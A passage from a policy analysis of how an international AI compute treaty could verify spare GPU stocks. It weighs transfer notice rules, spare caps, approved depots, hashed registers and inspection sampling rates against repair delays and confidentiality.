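Every check slows repairs a little, but the MIRI draft's transfer rule could slow them much more because it requires 14 days' notice. A replacement from another site would take at least 336 hours, compared with 24 hours for a repair in Meta's model. In that model, each tray fails once every 20,000 hours. If every repair needed a part from another site, the share of trays out of service would rise from about 0.12% (24/20,024) to about 1.7% (336/20,336).

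The effect on whole racks is larger, because some part of each rack fails about every 526 hours.

| Average repair time | Trays out of service | Racks out of service, with no spare trays inside them |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Meta's model) | 0.12% | 4.4% |
| 48 hours (for example, a part from a nearby depot) | 0.24% | 8.4% |
| 55 hours (one repair in ten waits 14 days) | 0.28% | 9.5% |
| 336 hours (every repair waits 14 days) | 1.7% | 39% |

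The last row is an extreme case, because many repairs need no new part and operators keep some parts on site. But the number of racks out of service would more than double even if only one repair in ten had to wait.

Operators would respond by keeping more spares on site, where a replacement needs no transfer. If one in ten tray failures in Meta's modelled cluster needed a new tray, the cluster would need about nine spare trays on site with overnight delivery from a depot, and about 85 with a 15-day wait (14 days' notice and a day for delivery). The 85 trays would hold only 170 GPUs, or 0.2% of the cluster, so operators could easily afford them.

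The rule is meant to control transfers, but it would also encourage operators to keep more hot spares inside racks, and power meters can't easily distinguish those from working chips. The four spare trays in Meta's preferred layout would nearly always be enough, because even with a 14-day wait for every tray, fewer than one rack in 2,000 would have more than four trays down at once.

### Approved stores, caps and later notice

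The treaty body could approve certain depots and routes in advance. An operator could then send a part from an approved depot at once, notify the inspectorate when it left and confirm its arrival. Inspectors could check the departure and arrival against the stock balance. Repairs would take a day or two, and several clusters could share a depot. However, the depots would need permanent monitoring, including some in other countries.

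A cap on the spare ratio would limit the large on-site pools that the notice rule encourages. But a flat percentage, like a START-style ceiling, would suit few operators. Under a 1% cap on cold spares, the fleet of 100,000 accelerators could hold 1,000, more than twice the 458 it needs with 30-day resupply and a 5% replacement rate. At the 0.45% replacement rate observed at the supercomputing center, it would need only 51. An operator with 64 GPUs couldn't keep a single spare under the same cap.

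Negotiators could instead calculate each cap from the operator's replacement rate and delivery time, with a minimum of one or two spares for small operators. The replacement rate would come from surrendered units and the delivery time from shipping records. An operator that exceeded its cap would have to explain why, as states did under the CFE treaty when they reported unusually high numbers of exempt weapons.

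A cap on hot spares would be less practical. Operators could evade it by running trivial jobs on idle chips and reporting those chips as in use. If they complied, the cap could force them to use less efficient layouts. An agreement that already limited the total number of accelerators, including spares, wouldn't need a cap on hot spares.

The treaty body could also let operators report replacements after making them. This would avoid delays, but with a five-day deadline, a state could move thousands of accelerators and complete the three-day training run described earlier before it had to report anything. A daily limit would prevent that. The fleet of 100,000 replaces about 14 accelerators a day and should need more than 25 only about one day in 500. If the operator could move up to 25 a day without prior notice, a five-day deadline would leave at most 125 movements unreported at any time.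 Larger shipments would still need approval.

Approved depots with a daily limit and the exchange of failed units would probably control diversion better than a 14-day wait for every spare, and repairs would be much faster. But this system would work only if the inspectorate could process notices every day. The 14-day rule needs less administrative capacity, so it might be useful for the first few months, while states compile their registers.

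### How much uncertainty to accept

The records that help inspectors would also help competitors and foreign militaries. A stock balance shows how often a company's chips fail, how quickly it replaces them and when it expands. Daley warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that chip availability and outage patterns may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. Harack and colleagues treat this trade-off between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

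Cryptography could limit what a register reveals. Shavit proposes that companies submit hashes of their training records. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that someone can check later but can't turn back into the original. For each spare, an operator could submit a hash of the serial number, the location and a secret random number, which would stop anyone from guessing the contents. Inspectors would choose entries at random, and the operator would reveal only those. If the operator had changed an entry after submitting its hash, the two would no longer match. Hashing would still show inspectors how many entries each register contained, and it would make it harder for them to notice that two operators had listed the same chip.

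Daley argues that operators should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He expects some information to leak even then, and he warns that the problem can reinforce itself, because states that fear spying restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty, and domestic opponents of the agreement then demand stricter inspections.

Negotiators would have to decide how much confidence they need, and could then calculate how many checks that requires. In a fleet of a million accelerators, 298 checks give a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of the listed units are missing, and 459 checks give a 99% chance. If those 10,000 missing accelerators were H100s, they could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in three days. With 1,000 H100s, the same training run would take about a month, and inspectors would have to make about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of noticing that they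 were missing. Inspectors would also have to visit often enough to notice the gap before the run finished.

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. Negotiators of an AI agreement who couldn't agree on access to storerooms might likewise leave out boxed accelerators, even though satellites and power meters can't detect them.
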